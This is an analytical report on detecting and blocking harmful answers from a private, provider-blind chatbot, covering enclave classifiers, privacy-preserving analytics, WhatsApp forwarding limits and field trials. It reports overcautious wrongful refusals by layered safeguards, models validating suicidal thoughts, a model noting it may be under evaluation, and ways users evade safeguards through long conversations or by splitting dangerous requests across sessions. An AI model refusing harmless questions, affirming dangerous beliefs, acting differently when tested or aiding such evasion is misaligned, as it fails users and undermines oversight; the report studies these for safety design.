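| Google's enclave analytics | Nobody, as long as the enclave holds | Noise added by attested code | Recorder transcripts, up to roughly 100,000 per batch |
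| DP-SPIN | A trusted organisation that holds the data | Noise and a cap on each user's influence | Tests on complaints and reviews |

### How rare harms disappear

Rules that hide small groups also hide rare harms, which are often the most severe. Suppose an assistant has ten million conversations in a month, and in 1,000 of them it tells someone with epilepsy to stop taking their tablets. An assessor analyses a random sample of 250,000 conversations and publishes only groups of at least 50. The sample will contain about 25 of the dangerous conversations. Even if they were all placed in a group of their own, that group would be too small to publish.

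A sample of 500,000 conversations would contain 50 dangerous ones on average, but almost half of such samples would contain fewer than 50. To have a 95% chance of getting at least 50, the assessor needs about 620,000 conversations, or twice that if only half of the dangerous ones end up in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a Clio run cost about $49 per 100,000 conversations. At that price, analysing all ten million would have cost about $4,900, so cost isn't a good reason to take a small sample.

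The 25 dangerous conversations probably wouldn't form their own group anyway. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the Clio-style groups averaged about 150 conversations. The 25 would most likely join a larger group of ordinary questions about epilepsy, whose description would fit the harmless majority.

Grouping conversations by what users ask makes this worse, because it puts right and wrong answers to the same question in one group. The assessor should instead have the model record what the assistant advised. "Told the user to stop epilepsy medication" could then become a group, and a doctor reading the list would recognise the danger even if the model had not flagged it.

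Noise can also hide what a group is about. In Urania, each conversation can contribute up to five keywords, so at ε = 1 for that step, the noise on each keyword's count has a standard deviation of about 7. With 200 keywords on the list, the noise will usually add more than 20 to at least one count. If 20 sampled conversations in a group share the keyword "seizure", an irrelevant keyword could easily outrank it. If neither "seizure" nor "epilepsy" is on the list, the description may never mention the problem, which is a serious weakness in a search for harms that nobody expected.

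Anthropic suggests running a separate classifier first and grouping only the conversations it flags. In the example, a classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100,900, of which 900 are dangerous. This raises the dangerous share from 0.01% to 0.9%, and only 50 of the 900 need to fall in the same group for it to pass the minimum.

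If a classifier trained on known harms chose which conversations to summarise, the summaries would miss unexpected harms. The filter could instead select conversations in which the user objects to an answer or reports feeling worse after following advice. Nobody would have to specify the harm in advance, but the filter would miss mistakes that users never notice.

Clio can't reveal harm that affects only one person, even with a perfect filter. If someone sinks deeper into a delusion over 60 conversations, Clio will drop any group made up of only that account, as it should to protect privacy. The Imperial team linked one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

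### Whether this could work on a provider-blind assistant

The published runs of Clio and Urania used conversations from services whose providers can read them. Google's Recorder app is the nearest documented case to a provider-blind assistant. Google's *Private AI Compute* states that Recorder uses Google's enclave service to summarise transcripts, and that not even Google can access the data processed there. Google also runs private analytics on Recorder transcripts, so the app combines a provider-blind AI feature with published totals. However, Recorder transcribes speech and doesn't answer questions about medicine or suicide.

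Doing the same for Incognito Chat would require an enclave that holds short summaries of many users' conversations long enough to compare them. This is a larger change than adding a counter, because a break-in would expose the summaries and not just zeros and ones. The descriptions would also need differential privacy, and results so far suggest that this would leave only broad topics.

Broad topics would still help testers design tests. If the descriptions showed that many people were asking Incognito Chat about stopping medication, testers could write 200 scripted questions on the subject and grade the answers themselves. Tiplines and volunteers would be a better way for a regulator to discover a rare and severe failure that nobody has thought of, because they have no minimum group size.

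## Stopping harmful answers before the user sees them

Once testers or volunteers find a dangerous kind of answer, the company has to stop its assistant from giving it. With an ordinary chatbot, software blocks many such answers and staff can review the conversations it flags. In a provider-blind chat, staff can't review anything, so the enclave has to block harmful answers on its own before the phone displays them.

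### One risky question inside the enclave

Suppose someone opens Incognito Chat, writes that they can't go on, and asks how many of their sleeping tablets would be too many. The phone encrypts the message and sends it with the conversation so far, and the orchestrator decrypts it inside the enclave. A safety classifier scores how likely the message is to involve self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the orchestrator can return a prepared reply with a helpline number. Otherwise the language model answers, and its training should lead it to withhold the number of tablets, respond to the person's distress and suggest a crisis service. A classifier can also check this answer before the enclave encrypts it for the phone.

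Christakis and Swire describe much the same process. They stress that Meta's outside systems never receive the question, the classifier's result or the refusal. Meta sets the threshold but can't see what happens when a message crosses it.

The text of any web search and the approximate length of the answer can still leak. Someone watching the encrypted traffic might guess that a very short reply was a stock refusal.

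### What Meta has documented

Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention moderation. The most direct account comes from Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, who briefed reporters that day. *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats* (Chan, 2026) reports him saying that the assistant would steer users towards helpful information if it could, then refuse, and eventually stop interacting with them. BBC's *WhatsApp launches totally private ‘incognito’ conversations with its AI chatbot* adds that the assistant would err on the side of caution and refuse requests that could be interpreted as harmful or illegal.

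Meta's white paper confirms that the system has safety checks but gives few details and doesn't name any classifiers. The enclave loads what the paper calls integrity models, and the public log covers their thresholds.

Christakis and Swire do name some filters: Llama Guard 2, which checks prompts and answers for harmful content; Code Shield, which looks for insecure program code; and CyberSec Eval 2. But CyberSec Eval 2 is a set of tests that developers run on a model to measure its cybersecurity risks, not a filter. Their source is a Meta post about Llama 3, a model from 2024, and they say Incognito Chat launched with a newer model, Muse Spark. The list is therefore a poor guide to what runs in the enclave today.

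A better guide is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published two weeks before Incognito Chat. It describes three layers of safeguards in Meta AI: safety training, classifiers that run while the assistant is answering, and guardrails in the product. Meta AI has to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and direct people who may be suicidal to crisis support. Meta keeps some details of its safeguards secret so that attackers can't exploit them. The report covers Meta AI in general, so outsiders can only infer that Incognito Chat has the same layers with the same settings.

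### Why blocks are weaker in a private mode

Christakis and Swire write that Meta AI temporarily blocks users who repeatedly try to get round its safeguards, and that this blocking can work entirely inside the enclave. Their evidence is a study by Christakis that was still unpublished when they wrote. Cathcart's remark that the assistant eventually stops interacting is consistent with such a block but doesn't show how long it lasts.

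Blocking a user within one conversation is easy, because the phone resends the earlier messages with each new one and the enclave can count the refusals among them. Once the user closes the chat, the enclave can no longer count those refusals. A longer block would need either a record on the phone, which the user might delete, or a signal to Meta to stop issuing anonymous tokens to that account, which would reveal to Meta that the account had misbehaved.

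The same limit affects a safeguard against much larger harms. Meta's pre-release tests could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Besides refusals, Meta's protections include systems that assess long-term patterns in a user's activity. A system that keeps nothing between sessions can't assess those patterns. Someone could ask for one harmless-looking step of a dangerous procedure in each of 20 Incognito sessions, and no classifier would process two of those requests together.

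Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concentrates on the version of the model that outside developers can build into their own software. Meta treats the added risk from that version as an upper bound for its other products, because developers can do more with the model than ordinary users can. This reasoning is sound for what the model can be made to do, but weaker for Incognito Chat because, although users can do less there, Meta has also given up watching for patterns.

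Age limits raise a similar problem. Meta applies stricter rules to users under 18, and Chan reports that people have to confirm their age before using Incognito Chat. But the enclave can't identify the user, so it can apply the stricter rules only if the phone sends the user's age group and the user reported it truthfully.

### How well classifiers and crisis responses work

OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives recent F1 scores of 76% to 83% for six models on two public sets of labelled messages. A classifier with an F1 of 80% might, for example, miss a fifth of the harmful messages, and a fifth of its flags might be wrong. In everyday use, a much larger share of its flags would be wrong because harmful messages are rarer. OpenAI also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of carefully labelled examples can do better than its new models.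 However, a provider-blind service can't collect such examples from its own users.

Harmful answers are harder to stop in long conversations. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), all the companies it discusses have filters that react to single messages, but safeguards weaken as a conversation continues, which can happen when a user slowly persuades a model to bypass its rules. A separate problem it lists is that training on people's ratings favours agreeable answers, so a model may affirm dangerous thoughts. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models over 11 and 101 turns and found that a safe first answer doesn't reliably predict whether later answers will be safe. Its failure rates wouldn't apply to most people in distress, who aren't trying to break the safeguards as its simulated users were. Even so, a company that tests only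 opening messages will miss failures that appear later in a conversation.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) is closer to the sleeping-tablet example. In the study, a language model played people in crisis over many turns. The rate of "high-intensity harm" was 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5, although both asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. Grok gave crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts. In another exchange, a chatbot told the user that their feelings were real and mattered, and listed two crisis lines, but the graders flagged the reply for validating harmful beliefs.

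A filter that only checks whether a reply contains a helpline number would have passed both replies. The enclave needs a classifier that also judges the rest of the answer, and it should read the whole conversation each time.

There is little public evidence on Meta AI itself. In August 2025, before Muse Spark, Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that rates technology for families, found that Meta AI's safety systems failed teenagers when they were most vulnerable, and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. Meta reported in April 2026 that Meta AI stayed below the company's limits for self-harm answers in every language tested, but gave neither the limits nor the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the limit was one bad answer in 20 or one in 2,000.

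The lack of figures matters most for languages other than English. Meta groups the most common languages on its services into buckets for testing. Suppose a bucket held ten languages with equal numbers of questions. If nine had a failure rate of 1% and the tenth had a rate of 11%, the average would be 2%, and speakers of the tenth language would get bad answers at more than five times the average rate. A language outside the buckets might have no test results.

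A crisis referral also has to suit the user's country. The American number 988 is useless to a Portuguese speaker in Mozambique. The app could use the phone's language and region settings to supply the right number, but Meta hasn't documented whether Incognito Chat does this. Testers could find out by writing 50 crisis conversations, having native speakers adapt them to 20 languages, and calling the numbers the app gives.

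### Sources the user can check

The user is the last safeguard against false answers that no classifier catches. When Incognito Chat searches the web, the user can see which sources it used. A parent who opens the cited package leaflet can then notice that the assistant misread it.

Citing sources often fails as a safeguard in practice. In the EBU and BBC's test of news answers, 31% had a serious sourcing problem, such as a source that didn't support the claim. People who turn off web search to keep their queries private also lose the sources, because the model then answers from its training alone. A second model inside the enclave could do some of the checking by comparing each claim with the retrieved page and removing any claim the page doesn't support.

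### Missed harms and wrongful refusals

Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks an answer stops more dangerous answers but also refuses more harmless questions. Suppose users ask a million questions, of which 1,000 are dangerous to answer. At a high threshold, the classifier stops answers to 700 of the dangerous questions and wrongly refuses 1,000 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it stops 900 and wrongly refuses 10,000. The lower threshold therefore wrongly refuses 9,000 more questions to prevent 200 more dangerous answers, or 45 for each additional answer prevented. That may be worthwhile for instructions on making a nerve agent, but it isn't for medicine doses if some of the 9,000 questions come from parents whose child has just swallowed something.

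Wrongful refusals also add up across layers. If the model and a classifier each independently refuse 5% of harmless questions, together they refuse nearly 10%. Meta's figures for cybersecurity show how large the effect can be. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the April 2026 system refused.

| Harmless requests refused | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI, Thinking mode | Meta AI, Instant mode |
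|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cybersecurity | 11.0% | 17.6% | 30.3% |
| Cybersecurity tasks using tools | 4.3% | 27.2% | 34.7% |

The share of attacks that got harmful cybersecurity help fell only from 9.0% to 8.2%. By these figures, the extra layers added many refusals but little safety, though they may do more against other harms. On a general set of harmless questions, Meta AI's Instant mode refused 5.1%, compared with 8.0% for the bare model.

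Better training can reduce both errors at once. In Meta's July tests, the updated model wrongly refused 5.7% of the harmless cybersecurity questions, down from 11.0%. On a test of attempts to talk the model into breaking Meta's content rules, the share that succeeded fell from 25.2% to 0.5%.

When a provider can read chats, its staff can find wrongful refusals by reading a sample of refused questions or looking for users who rephrase the same question three times. In Incognito Chat, Meta can't see either error. If a user closes the chat after a needless refusal, Meta can't distinguish that from a user leaving after a good answer. Cathcart's promise to err on the side of caution may therefore lead to far more refusals than Meta intended, without anyone at Meta noticing. Outsiders can measure some of these needless refusals with scripted tests, as long as the tests include plenty of harmless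 questions that sound alarming.

### Tuning without reading chats

To study ambiguous requests, Meta collected real Meta AI conversations in which users had corrected a misunderstanding, and treated each correction as evidence of what the person had meant. Muse Spark then inferred the right meaning 71.2% of the time. Users make the same corrections in Incognito Chat, but Meta loses this evidence because it disappears with the conversation.

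The closest substitute is ordinary Meta AI, where Meta can adjust a threshold and have people grade the results before using the same threshold in Incognito Chat. The main risk is that people ask the two services different things. A threshold that causes few wrongful refusals in ordinary Meta AI may cause many more in Incognito Chat if a larger share of the questions there concern health and distress. Meta should therefore grade results on sensitive topics separately and use those grades to set the threshold.

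Staged release limits the damage from a bad update. Meta first gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of users. A small first stage protects everyone else only if somebody can detect the fault before the next stage. In a provider-blind mode, detection requires a noisy count from the enclave, scripted tests of the new version, or conversations that users agree to share.

Consenting users can also supply examples for tuning. Christakis and Swire's "best guess" is that Meta will rely partly on users who choose to reveal an exchange by reporting a bad answer. Reports will include some wrongful refusals, which annoy people, but few confident errors that nobody noticed. Tuning only on reports could therefore make the assistant more permissive without making it more accurate.

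Synthetic conversations, in which one language model plays the user, can cover situations that volunteers won't share. But the assistant may recognise them as tests. In Meta's checks, Muse Spark wrote that it might be under evaluation in 19.8% of samples from public tests and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found an effect on behaviour in only three of the 20 evaluations it examined. Unpublished test conversations with realistic spelling and digressions seem safer.

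Christakis and Swire also mention federated learning, in which each phone uses its own user's data to calculate how a model should change, then sends only that change to a server, which averages the changes from many phones. A large language model is too big for this, but a small safety classifier might work. The phone would still need data on which refusals were wrong, perhaps from a "this was a harmless question" button. Christakis and Swire found no sign in the public documentation that Meta plans to do this.

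### Checks on the user's own phone

A phone can also check content after decrypting it. In *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (2020), Reis, Melo and colleagues found that people in public WhatsApp groups in Brazil and India kept sharing many false images after fact-checkers had debunked them. They proposed that WhatsApp turn debunked images into perceptual hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that tiplines use, and send a list of these hashes to users' phones. The phone would compare each image with the list and warn the user about a match, so WhatsApp would not need to see the image.

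The method only works on repeated content, so it would miss nearly all of an assistant's answers. It could catch a screenshot of a false answer that had spread from group to group, once a fact-checker had reviewed it. To check answers in a private chat, the phone would need a small classifier or a set of rules, such as maximum doses for common medicines. Checking on the phone adds little if answers are already checked in the enclave, where larger models can run, but it could protect people who use an on-device assistant.

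In 2021 Apple announced a plan to scan photos on users' phones, comparing them with a list of known child abuse images before the photos were uploaded to its cloud storage. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) objected that such a system lets whoever controls the list search private devices. The list contains digital fingerprints of images, which users can't read, so they can't tell whether a government has added a protest poster. The authorities could also demand that the scanner cover every file on the phone. The scanner would be a new target for hackers, and criminals could avoid a match by altering their images slightly. Apple later abandoned the plan.

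In Reis and colleagues' proposal, the phone only warns its owner of a match, whereas in Apple's it reports the match. A false warning briefly irritates the owner, who can ignore it. A false report can bring an innocent person to the attention of the police, and any report means the message is no longer private between sender and recipient.

A check meant only to warn the user can easily disclose information by accident. The phone reveals something about the user's images if it sends each image's fingerprint to a server for checking, downloads the fact-check only after a match, or counts its warnings and sends the total to the company. To avoid this, the phone must store the whole list and all the explanations in advance and send nothing back.

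The boundary is also easy to cross on purpose, because one update can make the same matching software report instead of warn. This is the strongest argument against scanning, and it also applies to the classifiers in Meta's enclave, which read every message and for now can only refuse. If an update made them report, someone would have to read the new program to find out, as with a harm counter.

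## Forwarding limits, corrections and what trials on WhatsApp found

WhatsApp's best-known measure against false rumours is a limit on how many chats a user can forward a message to at once. It needs no classifier because it works the same way whatever the message contains, and WhatsApp has tightened its limits four times since 2018. Researchers have run field trials in which they changed what people saw on WhatsApp, or sent them corrections, and then tested what participants knew. For an assistant that answers one person at a time, these trials are a better model than forwarding limits.

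### How the limits developed

In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp in India, and mobs killed people they believed were the kidnappers. Fortune (2018) reported that the Indian government had warned it might sue WhatsApp. On the day of that warning, WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018) announced a test of the first limits on forwarding.

| Date | New rule |
|---|---|
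| July 2018 | Users can forward a message to 20 chats at once, or five in India |
| January 2019 | The limit of five applies worldwide |
| August 2019 | Messages at least five forwards from their author carry the label "Forwarded many times" |
| April 2020 | Users can forward these labelled messages to only one chat at a time |
| May 2022 | Once someone has forwarded a message, later users can send it to only one group at a time |

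During Brazil's 2018 presidential election, campaigners asked WhatsApp to apply its Indian forwarding limit there too. The company refused and kept the limit at 20, according to *Fact and Friction* (Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami, 2023), a thorough outside study of how the rules work.

An encrypted app can enforce such rules because users' devices do the counting. WABetaInfo explains that each message carries a hidden counter, which goes up by one whenever somebody forwards the message. The recipient's app reads the counter and applies the matching limit. The counter doesn't record who wrote or forwarded the message, so it can't provide the tracing that some governments want.

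Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues tested the rules by sending messages between new accounts on three devices, and found that the counter measures the length of a forwarding chain, not how many people receive the message. If Ana writes a message and Bruno forwards it to five groups of 1,000 people, every copy counts as forwarded once. If the same message is passed privately along a chain of six people, it gets the "many times" label, although very few people have read it.

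The limits also apply to each act of forwarding, not to each person, so Bruno can forward the message to five groups and then choose another five. WhatsApp groups could have up to 1,024 members at the time of the study, so a first forward could reach 5,120 people. After the first forward, the message could go to four individuals and one group, or 1,028 people. Under the strictest rule, which allowed only one chat, it could still reach 1,024. The strictest rule therefore makes forwarding less convenient but reduces the largest possible audience for one forward by only four people compared with the previous limit.

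WhatsApp's count of forwards restarts at zero when someone sends a copy as a new message. *Don't Break the Chain* (Melo, Hoseini and colleagues, 2024) analysed about ten million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil and found that 59% of the duplicates of content that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" lacked the label. Some users were probably avoiding the limits on purpose. But a picture can also reach one group after six forwards and another after two, and the second copy then correctly has no label.

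### Why fewer forwards need not mean less harm

Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* (2020) states that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after the company limited forwarding to five chats. The one-chat limit on viral messages had a larger effect. About two weeks after that change, The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported the company's figure of a 70% drop in forwards of those messages. WhatsApp later gave Mozilla the two figures as "over 25%" and "over 70%".

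Outsiders can't check either figure. Both compare forwarding before and after a change, with no group of users who kept the old rules. This matters most for the 70%, because WhatsApp introduced the one-chat limit in the first weeks of the pandemic, when Meta had just seen a large increase in forwarding, some of which might have faded anyway. Fading interest alone probably doesn't explain a 70% fall in two weeks, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall the limit caused.

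The 70% figure also applies to only a small share of forwarded messages. Liu and colleagues analysed messages collected in Uttar Pradesh when all these limits were in force, and about 6% of the forwarded ones had reached the threshold of five.

About a fifth of the highly forwarded items that the project's fact-checker read were misinformation, while 57% were ordinary content such as good-morning greetings, advertisements, religious messages and local news. WhatsApp acknowledged to Mozilla that its forwarding limits also stop many benign messages.

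Suppose people forward 1,000 such messages a day, of which 200 are false, and a limit cuts the total to 300, which WhatsApp would report as a 70% drop. If the limit affects all messages equally, 60 false ones remain, and misinformation has also fallen by 70%. But people may stop forwarding greetings and still take the trouble to pass on an alarming rumour. If 150 of the remaining 300 messages are false, misinformation has fallen by only 25%.

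The "Forwarded many times" label has a similar weakness, because users have to decide for themselves whether repeated forwarding is a reason to doubt a message. WhatsApp told Mozilla that it had tested several styles of label and found that more complex wording could make the label less effective, especially for people who read poorly. WhatsApp has not published those tests.

### When a limit stops a rumour and when it only slows it

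Whether a rumour grows or dies out depends on how many new forwarders each forwarder creates. Multiplying the chats per forward by the readers per chat and by the share of readers who pass the message on gives an estimate of this number. In this illustration, one reader in ten forwards the message, each to as many chats as the limit allows.

| Chats per forward | 1 reader per chat | 10 readers per chat | 100 readers per chat |
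|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

If each forwarder leads to fewer than one new forwarder on average, each round of forwarding is smaller than the last. With one reader per chat, cutting the limit from 20 chats to five lowers that average from 2 to 0.5. At 2, one forwarder leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round, while at 0.5 the whole chain has about two forwarders on average before it ends.

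The same cut achieves much less in groups. With ten readers per chat, the number of new forwarders per forwarder falls from 20 to 5, which is still far above 1. The rumour then needs between seven and eight rounds, instead of four, to reach 160,000 new forwarders in a round. Even the one-chat limit doesn't stop a rumour if that chat is a group with 100 readers.

Real spread is slower than this because people in the same circles receive the same message from several friends. *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, by Melo and colleagues, took that overlap into account. The researchers mapped 414 public political groups in Brazil, 5,839 in India and 217 in Indonesia, and linked any two groups that shared a member. They then simulated a rumour spreading like an infection. A random user posts it to a limited number of groups, which exposes all their members. Each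 exposed member has a fixed chance of sharing it further, under the same limit, and the process repeats.

Melo and colleagues compared forwarding limits of five, 20 and 256 groups. Lower limits slowed the rumour by a factor of about ten in their results, though their conclusion gives a factor of up to 100 relative to the original limit of 256. But a highly contagious rumour still reached nearly everyone. With the timing of real images in India, 60% of users had received the rumour within 200 minutes, even with the limit of five. In Indonesia, where the network was smaller and slower, it took more than two weeks for more than 80% of users to share it.

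Delay can still prevent some harm, because people lose interest. About 80% of the real images that Melo and colleagues tracked disappeared within two days. If everyone has forgotten a rumour by the third day, a limit that slows its spread from one day to ten would keep it from reaching many people. The delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond. The simulation covered only public political groups and predates the one-chat limit, so it probably overstates how easily a rumour spreads on WhatsApp today.

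More recent data suggest that popular messages still multiply. Liu and colleagues estimated that each group passed a false message on to about 3.7 other groups on average, compared with 3.5 for ordinary viral messages and 2.9 for messages their fact-checker hadn't labelled. They inferred these paths from when messages appeared in roughly 2% of groups, so the small gap between false and ordinary viral messages is uncertain. They also had no data from before the limits, when the figures might have been higher.

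### Paying people to see less

Counts and simulations can't show how a rumour affects the people who read it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lottery to a changed or an unchanged version of the app. The two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the change. The researchers measure what people know and do, so they never need to read a message.

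Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, ran such a trial with more than 700 WhatsApp users before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, an account by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes the design. For three weeks, the treated group turned off the automatic download of pictures, videos and audio and agreed not to open any by hand, and the team monitored whether they kept to this. The trial restricted these forms because most political rumours on WhatsApp travel in them, and because asking people to give up the app altogether would have been impractical.

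After the election, all participants saw eight headlines, four true and four false, and said whether they had come across each one before and whether they believed it. The treated group remembered fewer of the false stories, by 0.38 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 35th percentile for false stories remembered. The group also remembered fewer true stories, though that drop was smaller.

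The treated group was no better at telling true from false, and neither political polarisation nor wellbeing changed. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who rarely received any became worse. These two effects roughly cancel out, and subgroup results are less reliable than the main result.

The belief result shows only how well people judge a rumour put in front of them, because the survey showed every headline to everyone, including people who had never seen it. Somebody who never receives a rumour can't act on it, however badly they would have judged it. The trial could also have missed a modest effect. If the 700 participants were split evenly, it was likely to detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more.

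A larger trial followed before elections in Brazil, India and South Africa in 2024. Ventura and Tucker (2025) report in their slides, *Deactivation Experiments*, that 2,426 people enrolled and 2,220 finished. One group avoided multimedia on WhatsApp for four weeks, and another limited its total time on the app. The limit was five minutes a day according to the slides, but ten according to the abstract of the trial's paper, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*. The control group changed its behaviour for only three days.

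The results were similar. Participants saw less misinformation and fewer uncivil arguments, but kept up less well with political news. Their political attitudes stayed the same. This time they did feel better, particularly those who spent the extra time offline. CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* outlines a further trial that will compare effects across countries with different levels of income, inequality and democracy.

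These trials rely on people's memory of what they saw. Someone who has promised to avoid videos may report seeing fewer rumours because they think that is the expected answer. Researchers can check for this by including an invented headline that nobody can have seen. If the treatment group claims to recognise it less often than the control group does, part of the measured effect comes from how people answer rather than what they saw.

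### Sending corrections and teaching people to check

Other trials added information instead of taking it away. *Countering Misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes a trial in Zimbabwe early in the pandemic, run with a trusted civil society organisation whose WhatsApp newsletter had about 27,000 subscribers. The researchers randomised when subscribers received messages correcting rumours about COVID-19, then surveyed 864 of them. Those who had already received the corrections scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on factual questions about the virus.

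The researchers also wanted to measure how many people were breaking the lockdown. Few would admit to it, so the researchers used a list experiment, in which each person sees a list of activities and states only how many they did. Half the people get the same list plus the sensitive activity. If the average answer is 2.0 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, about 30% of people did the sensitive activity, but no individual has revealed whether they did. By this method, the corrections reduced lockdown-breaking by 30 percentage points. List experiments give imprecise estimates in samples this small, and newsletter subscribers already trusted the sender, so the effect on an ordinary WhatsApp user could be much smaller.

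Bowles, Croke, Larreguy and colleagues encouraged people in South Africa to follow regular fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months (*Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks*, 2025). Participants learned the corrections and also became better at recognising false claims that the fact-checks hadn't covered. The second finding is more valuable because a correction normally fixes only one belief. Short text messages worked better than podcasts.

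Media-literacy training tries to teach that general skill directly, with uneven results. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021) tested an hour-long lesson given to 1,224 participants in their homes in Bihar, India, around the 2019 election. On average, participants became no better at identifying false stories, and supporters of the governing party became worse at rejecting stories that made it look good. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), a review of trials in poorer countries, found that neither short nor intensive training reliably produced lasting gains. It recommended cheap, brief interventions just before events such as elections.

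A later trial in Bihar is more encouraging. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, gave schoolchildren several months of classes on health misinformation, in a trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages. Four months after the classes ended, the students were still better at telling true information from false, and their parents had improved too. Lasting gains seem possible through months of schooling, though not through a tip on a screen, and no company could easily build such schooling into an app.

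### What carries over to an assistant

Forwarding limits do nothing about advice that stays in a private chat, and little when a user first shares it elsewhere. If a user pastes an assistant's answer into a family group, the app treats it as a new message from that user, so the forwarding count starts at zero and no limit or label applies. If users pasted 40 of a month's 2,000 dangerous answers into other chats, the limits would not affect the other 1,960, and the first readers of those 40 would see no warning.

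A label could help with the 40. When someone shares an answer through a button in the assistant's chat, the app could attach a mark such as "Written by AI" that stays with the message each time it is forwarded. Users could avoid the mark by copying the text, but most who share a recipe or a dose with relatives have no reason to hide where it came from. Even the first recipient could see from the mark that the message came from an AI, which a chain of forwards would not show them.

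Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues call the principle behind the limits friction, meaning deliberately making an action slower or harder. This principle may be more useful than the limits themselves. Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a "pause and reflect" step to forwarding during elections, and WhatsApp declined, partly because the step would slow harmless messages too. Private advice has no forwarding step to delay, so an assistant should add friction before the user acts. It can be more selective than WhatsApp because the enclave processes the text. When a parent asks for a children's dose, for instance, it could ask for the child's weight before answering, then ask the parent to compare the answer with the package leaflet.

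With corrections, the difficulty is finding the people who need them. The Zimbabwean organisation had a list of subscribers, but Meta has no list of who was told a wrong dose of a medicine in Incognito Chat. It could show a notice to everyone, but if 2,000 of five million users had received the mistake, only one in 2,500 people who saw the notice would need it, and users would soon learn to ignore such notices. The assistant could instead mention the correction whenever someone asks about that medicine again. This would need only a line in the system prompt and no record of past chats, but it would miss every parent who doesn't ask twice.

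The deactivation trials suggest that counting an assistant's errors is not enough to judge it. People who saw less on WhatsApp avoided false rumours but also missed real news. Similarly, people who stop using an assistant will avoid its mistakes but lose its correct answers, and how well informed they end up depends on whether they ask a pharmacist, search the web or guess instead. An assistant with a harm rate of 0.1% may still leave its users better informed than they would have been without it. Only a comparison between people who use it and people who don't can show whether it does, because the harm rate measures only the assistant's answers.

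### A randomised trial of an assistant

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomised people's use of a general AI assistant on WhatsApp to test whether its answers mislead them. The closest recent work is *Do WhatsApp news channels help users navigate the information environment?* (Mont’Alverne, Rossini and Kalogeropoulos, 2026), which reports a preregistered experiment with 601 participants in Brazil in late 2024. The experiment measured belief in misinformation, news fatigue and trust in the media. Channels send the same posts to every subscriber, so the results don't show whether a chatbot's answers mislead people, but a chatbot trial could use the same recruitment and outcome measures.

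To test the dose feature described above, in which the assistant asks for the child's weight and points to the leaflet, researchers would recruit parents who already ask the assistant about health and randomly give half of them the feature. In a provider-blind chat, the phone could store the assignment and send it to the enclave inside the encrypted request. Meta could then not tell from its ordinary servers who was in the trial.

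Two weeks later, every parent would get the same bottle, leaflet, syringe and description of a child with a fever, and would be asked to measure out a dose. Because the researchers know the right amount, they can count overdoses without asking what anyone typed. This also catches mistakes that users never noticed, which tiplines and report buttons miss. In the survey, the researchers should ask parents whether they sought medical help when they should have, how sure they were of their answer, and whether they gave up on the assistant because it asked too many questions. If a feature prevents overdoses by driving parents away from the assistant, those parents may just make their mistakes elsewhere.

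A trial needs more participants when the expected effect is smaller. Suppose 10% of parents measure out too much with the ordinary assistant and 7% do so when they use the new feature. If everyone in the treated group uses it, the trial needs about 1,350 parents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 40% use it, the treated group's rate falls only to 8.8%, and each group needs about 9,300 parents. Researchers should still compare everyone they assigned, not just those who used the feature, because the parents who choose to use it may be the careful ones.

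Trials can't measure the rarest harms directly. Detecting a fall in poisonings from 0.1% to 0.05% would take about 47,000 people in each group. The syringe task is a substitute whose outcome is common enough to count, but it is useful only to the extent that its results track real poisonings. Results from volunteers also may not hold for people who would never join a study about their private chats.

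Treated and untreated people also talk to each other. A mother with the new feature may tell the father what the leaflet says, and if he is in the control group, the trial will understate the benefit. The Bihar classroom trial found this kind of spillover between students and parents. The usual solution is to assign whole households to the same group, but this makes the estimate less precise unless the trial is larger. With two parents per household and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the trial would need about 1,760 people per group instead of 1,350. To measure spillover, researchers can also test a grandparent who looks after the child and isn't in the trial.

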